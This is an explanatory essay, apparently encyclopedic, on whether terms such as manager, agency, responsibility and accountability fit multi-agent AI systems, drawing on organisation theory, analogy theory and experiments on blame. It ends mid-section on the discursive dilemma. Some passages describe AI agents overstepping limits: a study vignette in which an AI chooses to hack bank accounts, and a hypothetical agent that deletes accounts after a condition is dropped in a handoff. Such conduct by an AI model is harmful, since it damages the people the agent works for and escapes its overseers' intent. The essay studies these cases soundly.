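# Whether organisational concepts such as agency and responsibility can describe AI systems

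## Organisational concepts and why they are applied to AI

Organisational concepts, such as role, authority, agency, responsibility and accountability, are ideas that people developed to describe or run companies, public agencies and other organised groups. Engineers and researchers now use the same words for artificial intelligence, especially for systems in which several AI programs divide a task between them. Whether the words mean the same thing when applied to AI is a question for organisation studies, philosophy and law.

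*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment with a system of this kind. The job is to fix an open issue in a software project and get the fix merged into the project the same night. One language model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, receives instructions that include the words "You are this build's manager". A second model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes the code. A review bot comments on the code before it is merged. No human is available to take over during a run.

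The job titles manager, coder and reviewer fit these parts to different degrees, though together they suggest three colleagues. "Coder" is close to literal, since Gemini does produce code. "Manager" is a larger claim. Opus has instructions to oversee the build and use its judgement about stepping in, which is some of what managers do, but a human manager would also have to answer to a superior if the build failed, and would have something to lose. "Reviewer" fits least well. The experimenters wrote the bot's messages in advance, including a demand for a better regression test and insults to the coding agent, so the messages do not depend on what the code contains.

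### Language models, AI agents and multi-agent systems

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. On its own, it only produces text. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* explains that developers turn a model into an agent by adding instructions and tools, which are outside functions such as a database search or a program that sends email.

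The surrounding software runs the model in a loop, giving it the goal and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with either a request to use a tool or a final answer. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, an error occurs or the run reaches a limit on the number of turns. OpenAI does not count a simple chatbot as an agent because the model does not control the sequence of steps. An AI agent, then, is a language model that has a goal, instructions and tools, and takes several steps without a human choosing each one. A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that exchange messages or share files to do a task.

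Some job titles given to AI agents have little basis in how the agents are built. OpenAI's guide includes sample code for a "manager" that coordinates a Spanish, a French and an Italian translator. The agent's name includes the word "manager", but its instructions begin "You are a translation agent", and the three translators are listed among its tools, just as a database query could be.

Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework gives a fuller version, with a manager, a researcher and a coder. Each agent consists of a name, a short description and a sentence or two of instructions, and the coder also has a tool for running code. The manager's own instructions are one sentence about coordinating a team efficiently. Microsoft adds fixed prompts from the paper on an earlier system, Magentic-One, and software that has the model draft a plan, pick the agent for the next step, assess progress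 and plan again if the work stalls. The sample stops after ten rounds. Microsoft warns that nobody has tested how well the arrangement performs outside the original Magentic-One design.

### What the words mean among people

Organisation theory is the study of how organisations form, divide and coordinate work, make decisions and adapt. It covers formal structure (who reports to whom, who decides what) as well as trust, incentives and habit. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) treats the field as tested knowledge about keeping complicated operations reliable, which is one good reason for engineers to be interested in it.

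"Agency" has two meanings that are easily confused. In philosophy and sociology, it is the capacity to pursue an aim through one's own choices. In law and economics, it is acting on behalf of someone else, the principal, as an estate agent does for the owner of a house. Someone who acts only for themselves has agency in the first sense but not the second. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". "Independently" refers to the first sense and "on your behalf" to the second, and a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

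An example makes the remaining words easier to tell apart. Suppose a software firm employs a release manager, who decides when new code goes out to customers. She skips a test she knows is important, and the release deletes customers' orders.

Her role is a position whose expected tasks, rights and duties will pass to her successor. Her authority is her recognised right to decide on releases and have the engineers comply. She is morally responsible, meaning that it is fitting to blame her for what she did, because she knew about the test and could have run it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair harm, and it will probably fall on the firm, which is a legal person separate from her and from its shareholders. Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can judge it and impose consequences. This definition is in line with the work of the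 political scientist Mark Bovens. The forum here might be the firm's directors.

Suppose the person in charge of a firm's software releases ran every test and a bug slipped through anyway. She is not to blame, but she must still explain herself to the directors, and the firm may still owe its customers money. Everyday English hides these differences, since one can call her "responsible" for releases and for the loss, and the firm "responsible" for damages. An engineer who writes that a reviewer agent is responsible for code quality may mean only that checking code is its task.

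### Describing, predicting and assigning duties

People also use concepts descriptively to name a pattern, predictively to forecast behaviour, and normatively to assign duties, blame or liability. A word can work well for one of these uses and badly for another. One example is "team lead" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for an experimental feature that is off by default, describes one running copy of the tool as the lead and others as its teammates. They share a task list and send one another messages through mailbox files.

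"Lead" is a fair description of the main session, which starts the teammates, creates and assigns tasks, and combines the results. A reader who knows what team leads do will get a roughly correct picture of who does what.

An organisational term such as "lead" is an unreliable basis for predicting how AI agents will work together. When a Claude Code teammate has to plan first, it sends the lead a request for approval, but the software approves the plan on arrival without the lead reviewing it. Anyone who has worked in an office would expect the lead to read the plan first. They would also expect a deputy to take over if the lead dropped out, but no teammate can become lead. Other predictions are correct. Anthropic warns that the lead sometimes starts on the work itself instead of waiting for its teammates, as a newly promoted manager might. This similarity is not evidence of a common cause,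 however, and without knowing the cause it is hard to say when a prediction will fail.

The word "approval" does not help assign blame in Claude Code. Suppose a lead agent approves a teammate's plan, and the plan leads to the loss of important files. In a human team, the person who approved the plan would take on part of the blame. In Claude Code, the lead may have approved the plan without reading it, and Anthropic's rules do not let one agent consent on the user's behalf. Requests for permission to edit files or run commands appear in the lead's session for the human user to answer. In automatic mode, the tool treats a claim of approval relayed from one agent to another as untrusted input. Duties can also apply where it is doubtful that such words describe the software. For example, a legislature could make firms liable for whatever their AI purchasing agents buy and leave open whether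 the software has aims of its own.

### Borrowing in both directions

Ideas had moved between organisation theory and AI for decades before people began to describe language models as managers. The central figure is Herbert Simon, who helped to found AI and did much of the early work on decision-making in organisations. In papers of 1955 and 1956 he set out bounded rationality, the idea that even rational people can consider only so much and therefore look for a solution that is good enough. In the same period he was working with Allen Newell on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in mathematical logic. Csaszar and Steinberger (2022), in *Organizations as Artificial Intelligences*, compare bounded rationality to computer chess. A chess game has something like 10⁴⁶ reachable positions, so a program searches a tiny part of them and settles for the best move it has found, much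 as an executive does when there are too many options to consider.

Their review covers more than 100 works of organisation theory that depend on ideas from AI. Some borrow directly. James March and Herbert Simon used the mathematics and block diagrams of early control theory to develop the idea that a firm changes course when its performance falls below an aspiration level, much as a thermostat responds when the temperature falls below its setting. March's much-cited 1991 paper on exploration and exploitation, the choice between trying new things and making the most of known ones, built on John Holland's genetic algorithms, programs that search for solutions by imitating mutation and selection. March's model was itself a kind of genetic algorithm, in which a population of employees had beliefs in place of genes.

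Csaszar and Steinberger say that organisation theory borrowed from AI because programs and organisations are both artificial systems for pursuing intelligent behaviour. They found their papers by searching for AI terms and looked for illustrations, so their review cannot be used to estimate what share of organisation theory came from AI, but it gives a good idea of what kinds of ideas were worth borrowing. They group the borrowed ideas under search (finding options), representation (modelling a situation) and aggregation (combining partial judgements). None of the ideas in their table concerns blame or who must answer for a decision.

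AI researchers also borrowed from the study of organisations. Simon traced his work on problem-solving programs back to his earlier studies of organisations, so it is hard to say which field bounded rationality belongs to. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems (programs that apply the codified knowledge of specialists), had been a research assistant to Simon and Richard Cyert, and part of his job was to extract business knowledge from managers.

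Multi-agent research, the study of groups of interacting programs, borrowed organisational concepts most openly, well before language models existed. *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (Abbas, Shaheen and Amin, 2015) surveys that work and traces its idea of organisation to human businesses, giving "Manager" as an example of a role that a software agent might take on. Designers who specified only the individual agents could not foresee what the whole group would do, so some began to specify the group's structure as well. An earlier survey by Horling and Lesser had listed nine structures, including hierarchies, teams, markets and matrix organisations. The 2015 paper repeats its conclusion that none is best in every situation, which organisation theorists had long accepted about firms.

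In this older research, Jacques Ferber and colleagues held that a description of the organisation should leave out the agents' mental states. "Manager" then referred only to a position in the organisation. Language models make this principle harder to follow, because an agent with that title now writes fluent English in a manager's voice. Xian and colleagues observe that such agents can simulate more of human interaction than earlier software could but have no human experience, and they see a problem in ascribing human-like agency to these agents.

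The newer systems have also dropped some features of the older ones. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) makes this criticism with a travel-booking example. If there is no flight home on the last day, the flight agent has to extend the trip, and the hotel agent must then add a night. Classical multi-agent planning requires each agent to know which others depend on its work. Many current agents exchange messages but have no shared model of goals, resources or dependencies. Such a system may be described as a team but lack part of what helped earlier software agents coordinate.

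### Agents at work inside firms

Applying organisational concepts to AI was long a matter for specialists, but it became a practical matter once companies began to give AI agents real work. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes how MetaGPT and ChatDev, two early systems of language-model agents, split software development into fixed stages and specialist roles. Commercial tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code now run several agents side by side. Designers copy human practice on purpose. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (Cai et al., 2025) lists it as a source of ideas for agent workflows, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents an architect, a coder, a tester and a reviewer as a team that "mirrors a real engineering organization". *From Skills to Talent* (2026) extends the comparison to a whole company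 with a CEO.

Companies also use these systems alongside human employees. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a case study from an established enterprise in which one engineer coordinates four agents that handle product analysis, specification and two kinds of development. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a product from the software company ServiceNow in which one agent coordinates specialised agents across a firm's departments. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* includes advice on how to organise them. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, predicted in 2025 that every company's IT department would become the human resources department for AI agents.

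Scholars disagree about how literally organisational concepts apply to AI. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, applies them literally. It argues that any group pursuing goals has to solve the same problems of organising, whatever its members are made of. *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence*, in the Journal of Management Studies, presents the view that AI is a capability that arises only when people and algorithms work together, not an entity. On that view, it is a mistake to give AI a title such as "manager", because the title treats it as an entity.

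Organisational terms already affect what a firm's staff check and whom they ask when something breaks, so the firm cannot wait for scholars to agree. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes accountability in work with agents as "contractual", meaning relative to a written specification. Comparing output with a specification is a sensible test, but a program can pass or fail it without anyone having to explain anything. A firm that mistakes this test for accountability in the ordinary sense may discover after an accident that no one was answerable. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) considers agent systems only a partial analogue of human organisations, and says that a law firm's lawyers remain accountable for the advice even when agents review its contracts.

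## How a concept is carried over, and two ways it is distorted

Calling a program a manager is an analogy. The speaker sees that the program resembles human managers in one respect and expects other facts about managers to be true of it too. Even if the resemblance is real, it is poor evidence of a resemblance in another respect unless something connects the two.

### How analogies work

The philosopher Mary Hesse supplied the usual vocabulary for carrying a concept over in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). Her example is the physicist's picture of a gas as a crowd of billiard balls. Balls and molecules both move and collide, and Hesse called such shared features the positive analogy. Balls are also red or white, and molecules are not, so colour belongs to the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of the features that nobody has checked yet. Hesse thought a model was useful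 to a working scientist because of its neutral analogy, which is where new predictions come from.

Transferring a concept to an AI system should work the same way. One lists what the concept involves among people, checks each item against the system, and keeps the unchecked items as open questions. In practice, giving a system a job title implies everything on the list at once, and few people go back to check it.

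The psychologist Dedre Gentner explained in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) why some shared features count for more than others. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the idea that a light body revolves around a heavier one because of an attraction between them, but they don't conclude that the nucleus is hot and yellow like the sun. Gentner held that people prefer systems of connected relations, above all causal ones, to isolated matches.

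An agent's title, its human first name and its managerial prose are all surface features in this sense. Its assignment of tasks to other agents is a real relation. But most of what people know about management depends on why subordinates comply. Staff do what a manager asks because they accept her right to ask and because she can affect their pay and prospects. A worker agent complies because the software puts the request into its input and its developer trained the model to follow requests that appear there. Someone who reasons from human managers will therefore predict quite well that the work gets handed out, but much less well what happens when the request is foolish, which a human subordinate might resist by arguing, stalling or going over the manager's head.

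Organisation scholars have also had to think about this, because they borrow so much from psychology and sociology. In *The Practice of Theory Borrowing in Organizational Studies* (2009), David Whetten, Teppo Felin and Brayden King distinguish borrowing across contexts from borrowing across levels, such as from the individual to the organisation. Learning is a familiar example of borrowing across levels. A person who learns something remembers it. A company may "learn" from an accident by writing a new procedure whose purpose none of its current staff understand, and it may "forget" when one engineer resigns. The word can be used for companies, but only once someone has specified what in the company does the remembering.

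Multi-agent systems make it easy to confuse the properties of one agent with those of the whole system. A careful reviewer agent does not make the system careful if no other part acts on its comments. Nor does a system's reliability show that its agents are reliable, because the software may check their work well enough to produce reliable results from unreliable agents.

### What holds a group together

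Organisational concepts combine a functional problem with a social foundation, and the two no longer occur together when the concept is applied to AI. A functional problem is one that any system of cooperating parts must solve, such as dividing work or passing on information. A social foundation is whatever makes the concept work among people, such as employment, trust, reputation, professional identity or fear of sanction. For example, deciding whether a new version of a program is ready for customers is a functional problem, because someone or something has to decide no matter who does the work. When a human release manager decides, her decision also has social foundations, since engineers respect her judgement and she wants to keep her job.

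Liu builds a theory on this distinction. He argues that groups of AI agents share five problems with human organisations: dividing work, coordinating parts that depend on one another, falling into recurring routines, passing work across boundaries and producing results that no single member could claim. This is why he thinks organisation theory applies to them. He calls them only a "partial organizational analogue" because they are held together by prompts, stored memory, records of earlier steps, fixed data formats, tools, automatic checks and permissions rather than by trust, employment and identity. A reviewer agent, for example, reviews because its prompt and the surrounding rules lead it to, and it has no profession whose standards it could violate.

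Permissions show how different the substitute can be. A clerk who could transfer the firm's money to himself usually refrains, partly from honesty and partly from fear of prison. With an AI agent, the designer can withhold access to the payment system. This is more dependable than honesty in the cases the designer anticipated, but it gives no protection in a case the designer overlooked, where an honest clerk would still hold back.

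Liu's list of substitutes oddly omits the model's training. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing by and about people at work, which may be why an agent writes like a manager when its prompt gives it that role. Training may also lead a model to decline a harmful request that its permissions allow. Training could reproduce some of the behaviour that social foundations produce, though it is not a social foundation itself. Tests would be needed to show how far it does so.

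The mechanism in Liu's theory is a cost. Economists since Ronald Coase have explained the existence of firms partly by the cost of finding, bargaining with and monitoring outside suppliers. Liu's counterpart, contextual transaction cost, is the cost of making information usable when it passes from one agent to the next. He writes it as a weighted sum of six terms: the text to process and the delay, the number of handoffs, what summaries leave out, drift in meaning, the work of checking, and governance. Splitting a job between agents pays if

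gains from specialisation + parallel work + diversity + checking > contextual transaction cost + computing cost + governance risk,

where each term is the change that the split brings about. Theory does not fix the weights, so the inequality forecasts little by itself, and Liu tries it out on simulated and recorded runs. It is still informative to see what the sum omits. Opportunism, the pursuit of one's own interest at a partner's expense, is a central cost in the economics of human firms, and Liu gives it no term of its own. The omission fits his view that agents do not form coalitions or defend their status. In Hesse's vocabulary he has placed opportunism in the negative analogy, and for any particular model it might be wiser to leave it in the neutral one.

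People do not always have the full set of social foundations either. Volunteers on an open-source software project have no employment contract, and an emergency crew may consist of strangers, yet both groups are organised. So a missing foundation does not rule a concept out. One has to ask what that foundation did, and whether anything in the AI system does the same job.

### A manager agent, feature by feature

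The manager agent in Microsoft's Agent Framework is a convenient test case. The table sorts some features of human managers by whether such an agent has them.

| Feature of human managers | In the manager agent | Hesse's term |
|---|---|---|
| Splits up a job and hands out the parts | Present | Positive |
| Follows progress and revises the plan | Present, when the software prompts for it | Positive |
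| Can promote, reward or dismiss people | Absent | Negative |
| Has pay, a career and a reputation at stake | Absent | Negative |
| Struggles when too many people report to her | Unknown until someone tests it | Neutral |
| Clings to a failing plan because it was hers | Unknown until someone tests it | Neutral |
| Judges her staff better after months with them | Depends on what the system stores between jobs | Neutral |

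The features in the positive rows solve functional problems, while those in the negative rows are social foundations. This is probably because designers copied a manager's tasks but had no way to copy a manager's career.

An engineer could learn something from the neutral rows. Human managers stick with failing plans partly to justify themselves, but a model might do the same merely because the old plan is still in its input. An engineer could test this by giving the agent a failing plan, labelling it as the agent's own in half the runs and as another agent's in the other half, and comparing how often the agent abandons it. If the label makes no difference, the human explanation does not apply, even if the agent rarely abandons the plan. Overload may also work differently in people and models. A person has limited attention and a model can take in only a limited amount of text, so both may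 struggle with too many subordinates, but there is no reason to expect them to struggle at the same number.

A table like this describes one system at one time. Adding a memory of past jobs could change the last row, and a new model could change others. Someone who fills in the table without examining the system can also distort it in two ways. They might mark stubbornness as present because managers are stubborn, or delete the row because they assume software cannot be.

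### The anthropomorphic error

Anyone who marks a human feature as present without checking risks the anthropomorphic error of assuming that an AI system has the social or mental foundations that a concept has among people. Programmers have long worried about this error. The computer scientist Drew McDermott coined "wishful mnemonics" for names such as UNDERSTAND, which a programmer gives to a piece of code and then partly believes describe what it does. Another example is the "manager" in OpenAI's sample code, whose instructions describe a translation agent.

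*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) collects 21 concerns about treating AI as human-like and sorts them into risks to users' beliefs, to their feelings, to their control over their own decisions, to moral judgement, and to institutions. It is a narrative review and does not estimate how common or serious each risk is. Some of the concerns are supported by experiments, while others are only plausible.

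For organisational concepts, the important concern is responsibility, and Freire and colleagues cite an argument from the philosopher Adriana Placani. People who see a system as human-like begin to judge whether it deserves trust, as they would a colleague. But people who trust a colleague expect her to care that they rely on her, and an AI system, in Placani's words, "lacks the capacity to be moved by trust or a sense of goodwill". Once people treat the system as a moral actor, they are also inclined to blame it, which shifts blame away from the firm that built or deployed it. Freire and colleagues give the phrase "the AI decided" as an example of how this happens in companies.

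The first, philosophical part of the argument is persuasive for current systems. The last step is a claim about what people do, and it could be false even if the philosophy is right.

### Experiments on wording, titles and blame

The largest direct test of wording found almost no effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 US residents read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half the texts used phrases such as "how they think", and the other half were the same articles in plainer language. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for invented harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. With both technologies pooled, Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and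 no effect, favoured no effect on the ranking of any of the three parties. For the texts about language models alone, they favoured no effect only for the developer and were inconclusive for the user and the AI.

A further 97 people read warnings about AI catastrophes, as a check on whether one reading session could change opinions at all. They came away with a much worse view of AI's effect on society, but their rankings of users and developers hardly changed. The check therefore shows that the survey can detect a change of opinion about AI, but not that it can detect a change in blame. Rankings can also miss such a change, because a reader might come to think the AI somewhat more responsible and still put it last.

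Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, measured responsibility for a single accident on a finer scale, from 1 to 100. Their 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version the program "made an error", and in the other it generated a recommendation. The AI's average responsibility rating was 49.9 in the first version and 49.1 in the second. A difference appeared only in a statistical model that let the effect vary with experience. Students who knew little about AI gave it more responsibility when the text presented it as an agent (p = 0.032), and the company received less in that version (p = 0.036).

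The second finding is shaky, since the company's raw average was slightly higher in the agent version, 72.1 against 69.3. The researchers reasonably reply that averages mean little when so many ratings are 0, 50 or 100. Still, an effect that was found in 122 students and depends on the choice of statistical model needs to be replicated. Only one of the two texts calls the advice an error, so they also differ in more than grammar. In the doctoral dissertation *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, Petersen (2025) reports that agentive wording can raise an AI's perceived responsibility for good outcomes as well as bad ones, and considers the risk greatest for readers who already tend to think of AI as human-like. In the student experiment, scores on a questionnaire about that tendency did not predict responsibility ratings.

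Job titles are closer to the subject than newspaper prose, and one large experiment has studied them. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary paper, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources and asked them to review five documents containing errors. Managers in the same field saw the same documents, but some were told that an AI tool had produced them, some that an AI employee had, and some that a human employee had. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the AI employee was named ALEX-3 and the managers had 20 minutes.

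Across the whole sample, calling the AI an "employee" instead of a "tool" made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. It did among the 23% of managers surveyed whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts. In that group, managers who heard "AI employee" caught fewer errors (a fall of 7 percentage points, or about 16%) and asked for further review more often (a rise of 22 points). They also assigned about 9 points less accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. One manager told the researchers that a mistake was the technology's fault and not a person's, even though nobody would give the AI a bad performance review or dock its bonus. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for cases like this, where people see the AI as responsible but only people and firms can be held to account.

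This is the best evidence so far that an organisational title can weaken oversight, but it comes from a subgroup of at most about 290 people divided between three labels. Firms that put AI on their organisation charts are also larger, more often in technology or finance, and have managers who are keener on AI, so something other than the chart may explain the result. The Boston Consulting Group's summary of an article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, already gives the fall in errors caught as 18% without mentioning the subgroup.

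MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports that managers checked work most carefully when they believed a human had done it. If calling the AI an "employee" had simply led managers to anthropomorphise it, they would have checked its documents just as closely. They seem to have applied only part of the concept to the AI, the idea that a subordinate owns her mistakes, without the habit of checking a subordinate's work.

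Effects are much larger when the experimenter changes what the AI does and keeps its human-likeness the same. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, wrote a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and takes the money. In one version the user orders the hacking, in another the user only asks for money and the AI chooses to hack, and in a third the AI also sets the goal. About 160 people each read one version and rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100.

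| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 | 0.96 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 | 0.48 |
| AI chose both | 73.2 | 49.4 | 0.44 |

The effect size is the gap between the two ratings divided by the spread of that gap across participants, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 large. Participants blamed the AI more when it chose the harmful means, and also giving it its own goal did not increase the blame further. In a later experiment Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the order and a human did the hacking. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause than they had judged an AI that did the same thing. Adding a developer to the story made participants see the user as less of a cause, but did not reduce how much they saw the AI as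 one.

Other research on blame for machines is mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both had made a mistake, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. The stories and comparisons differ too much to support an overall conclusion. But if the pattern in the bank story is general, the harm in a phrase such as "the AI decided" depends on whether readers rely on it to learn who made the decision. Readers who already know who set the system up can probably ignore the human-like verb, but those who learn from it that the AI chose the harmful step, when a manager had ordered it, are likely to blame the wrong party.

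### When human terms are useful

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a respectable defence of using human terms for AI systems. Taking this stance means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those goals. Dennett's example is a chess program. Working out its next move from the code would take a very long time, but any chess player can predict that it will rescue its queen because it "wants" to keep her. Similarly, "the manager will give the task to another agent if the coder gets stuck" is a quick prediction about a multi-agent system, and often a good one.

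Freire and colleagues read the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what the system is. Dennett went further and held that anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the full sense. On either reading, the defence justifies using the stance only for prediction, and only while the system keeps behaving as the assumed goals require. The unread plan approvals in Claude Code show that there is no warning when the system stops doing so.

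Being able to predict a system's behaviour does not justify blaming the system for it. A person can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win, without thinking that it behaved badly when it beat a child.

### Human terms in law and policy

Loose wording matters more in a statute than in a newspaper because regulators have to apply it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary on policy language, objects to rules under which "AI makes a decision". The phrase conflates a system's output with a person's choice to act on it. Suppose a benefits office automatically stops every payment that a program scores above 0.6 for risk of fraud. Saying "the AI refused the claim" leaves out that people in the office chose the 0.6 threshold and chose to stop payments automatically.

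The commentary recommends using verbs such as "detect", "classify" and "rank" for systems, and reserving "decide" for the human or institutional act that has legal effect. It also recommends that laws name the firms involved. Instead of stating that AI verifies identity, a statute can require a named contractor to run a face-matching program, trained on specified data by a named developer, within set thresholds. Similar precision helps in purchasing rules, because a buyer cannot test a requirement that a system "see an apple" unless it states the image conditions and the acceptable error rate.

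Brookings supports the advice partly with psychology, but the experiments on wording back that part only weakly. The argument from legal drafting is stronger and does not depend on how readers react, since a regulator has nobody to fine if a clause puts a duty on "the AI".

The commentary goes too far in another direction when it states that AI systems do not choose objectives. A manager agent writes the objectives of the agents under it, even if this need not count as a decision in law. An investigator who wants to know why a multi-agent system deleted a database needs a word for the step at which one agent told another to do it, and describing only people as choosing would hide that step.

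### The reductionist error

Cutting too much away is the reductionist error, and it happens either to the concept or to the system.

A concept shrinks when people keep only the part of it that is easy to build. This often happens when roles become prompts. The instruction "You are the reviewer; block unsafe code" gives an agent a task, but the software around the agent determines whether it has the right to block anything. If a coding agent can merge its work regardless of the review, the reviewer's role exists only in the prompt, and studying the prompts alone will not reveal this. Accountability shrinks in the same way when a firm equates it with a log. A complete record of every message and tool call is very useful to an inquiry, but it does not oblige anyone to answer for what happened, and a firm can store logs for years without anyone reading them.

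In AI systems, a common form of the error is to examine models only individually. Suppose a user writes "delete the test accounts once finance has confirmed". A planning agent summarises this for a second agent as "delete the test accounts", and the second agent deletes them without waiting for finance. Tested alone, the second agent would pass, because it carried out its instruction exactly. The planner might also score well on a test of whether its plans are clear and complete in outline. Testing the agents separately cannot detect that the condition was lost in the handoff.

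How people divide a system into components also affects whom they hold responsible. In another of their experiments, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model and an agentic tool that acted on the model's output, and participants judged the tool to be more of a cause than the model. Different companies may supply the two parts, so a firm that asks only about "the model" could overlook the supplier whose software took the action.

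The other distortion is to call the whole arrangement a mere tool. The business anthropologist Mack (2026) makes a good case for the tool view in *Beyond the Human Metaphor*, arguing that describing AI as human-like leads firms to expect an understanding of context that the systems lack, and to undervalue their staff's judgement. She would rather companies treat AI as "a powerful tool" with clear limits and keep people's roles equally clear. The description works well for one of her examples, a journalist searching a newspaper's archive with an AI program.

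The tool analogy works less well for a group of agents. Like other analogies, it has a negative part, since tools, unlike agents, do not write instructions for one another. Liu, who calls the tool view instrumentalism, points out that by the time a lawyer or engineer sees a result, several agents may have planned, searched, drafted and revised it. The human user inherits all those intermediate choices. Even Mack uses an organisational word when she says that employees who give AI its instructions become its "managers".

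Reduction makes claims testable, which is a defence at least as good as Dennett's. An engineer can plant 100 bugs in a program and count how many a reviewer agent flags, whereas nobody knows how to check whether the agent cares about quality. Testing one component at a time also helps engineers locate faults. The defence holds as long as people remember which part of the concept they measured. If the agent flags 95 of the bugs, a firm has good evidence of its ability to find bugs of that sort, but no evidence about whether it can stop a release or who will answer to customers for the bugs it misses.

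## Agency as the capacity to act in companies and in AI systems

Agency, in the sense of pursuing aims through one's own choices, is easier to apply to AI than most organisational concepts because philosophers had already extended it to companies. People say that Microsoft intends to increase its profits, and economists explain a good deal about firms by treating them as decision-makers. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List takes these descriptions literally. He argues that companies and some AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and make a difference to society, so people who accept agency in companies should be open to it in machines.

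### What an agent needs

List's argument about companies begins with the claim that social scientists cannot make sense of what certain organised groups do without treating them as agents. When an explanation requires some property, people have a provisional reason to believe the property is real, which is also why physicists believe in electromagnetic fields. The argument leaves out many groups. Ascribing aims to a group of pedestrians who happen to be on the same street explains nothing, and a strike, though coordinated, is still something individual workers do together.

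Agency may not be indispensable to these explanations. A full enough account of a firm's managers, contracts and bonuses might predict a price rise without mentioning anything the firm wants. Nobody has such an account of a large company, so the argument for agency rests partly on what observers don't know. AI systems vary widely in how easily they can be predicted without reference to aims. The "manager" in OpenAI's sample code is simple enough to predict from its instructions, so ascribing aims to it adds little. Ascribing aims adds more for a coding agent that works for an afternoon, since nobody can calculate what it will do from a language model's billions of numbers.

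List defines an intentional agent as something with representational states, which encode how things are; motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and a capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. His example is a man who wants tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen and goes to get it.

A supermarket chain has representational states in its stock records. These records guide its orders, and errors in them can lead it to order milk it already has. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) locates a language model's representational states in its weights, the numbers that training fixes, and in its activations, the temporary values it computes from its current input. An AI agent also has a record of the job so far. If someone changes a file after the agent has read it, the agent may keep working from the old version, much as the supermarket does with a faulty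 stock count.

The chain's motivational states include the targets its directors adopted and the budgets that follow from them. These targets and budgets can remain in place even after all the directors have been replaced. In a language model, Dai counts the user's prompt and any further training that shaped the model's behaviour as motivational states. The prompt and the training can conflict, as when a user asks for something the model's training inclines it to refuse. Companies have similar conflicts, for example between sales staff and lawyers. List does not think disagreement inside a group counts against its agency, provided observers still need the group's aims to explain what it does overall.

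A company acts through employees who sign contracts and drive lorries, and an AI agent acts through its tools. A coding agent, for example, can change a file, run the program and, if it fails, try something else.

On a plain reading, a current AI agent meets all three conditions. But the conditions are not demanding. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit illustrated them in an earlier book with a simple robot, and List accepts that many animals meet them too. Meeting them does not show that a system can judge its own choices as right or wrong, an ability List treats as a further requirement for bearing responsibility.

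List's conditions also give an observer specific states to look for inside the system. For Dennett, a system was an agent if the intentional stance successfully predicted its behaviour, whereas List treats that success only as evidence that the right states exist. A user who thinks the lead in Claude Code uses judgement to approve plans might predict its approvals correctly for weeks, and would discover that they are automatic only by looking at the software.

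List even calls companies a special case of AI, with social instead of electronic hardware. The claim rests on multiple realisability, the philosophical idea that different materials can do the same job, as a spring and a quartz crystal can both keep time. This idea is a good reason not to rule out electronic agents in advance, but it gives no reason to think that a particular program is an agent.

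### Why a group's judgements can differ from its members'

The discursive dilemma shows that "the company thinks" cannot always be shorthand for "most of its directors think". Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, presents the dilemma as a general form of the doctrinal paradox, which legal scholars had found in courts with several judges.

Suppose three directors must decide whether to launch a product. Let *p* be "the product is safe" and *q* be "the product will sell". They agree to launch if and only if both are true.

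| | *p* | *q* | *p and q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A board of three directors can reach inconsistent conclusions by majority vote even when each director's views are consistent. For example, it can decide, by two votes to one each time, that a product is safe, that it will sell, and that these two claims are not both true.

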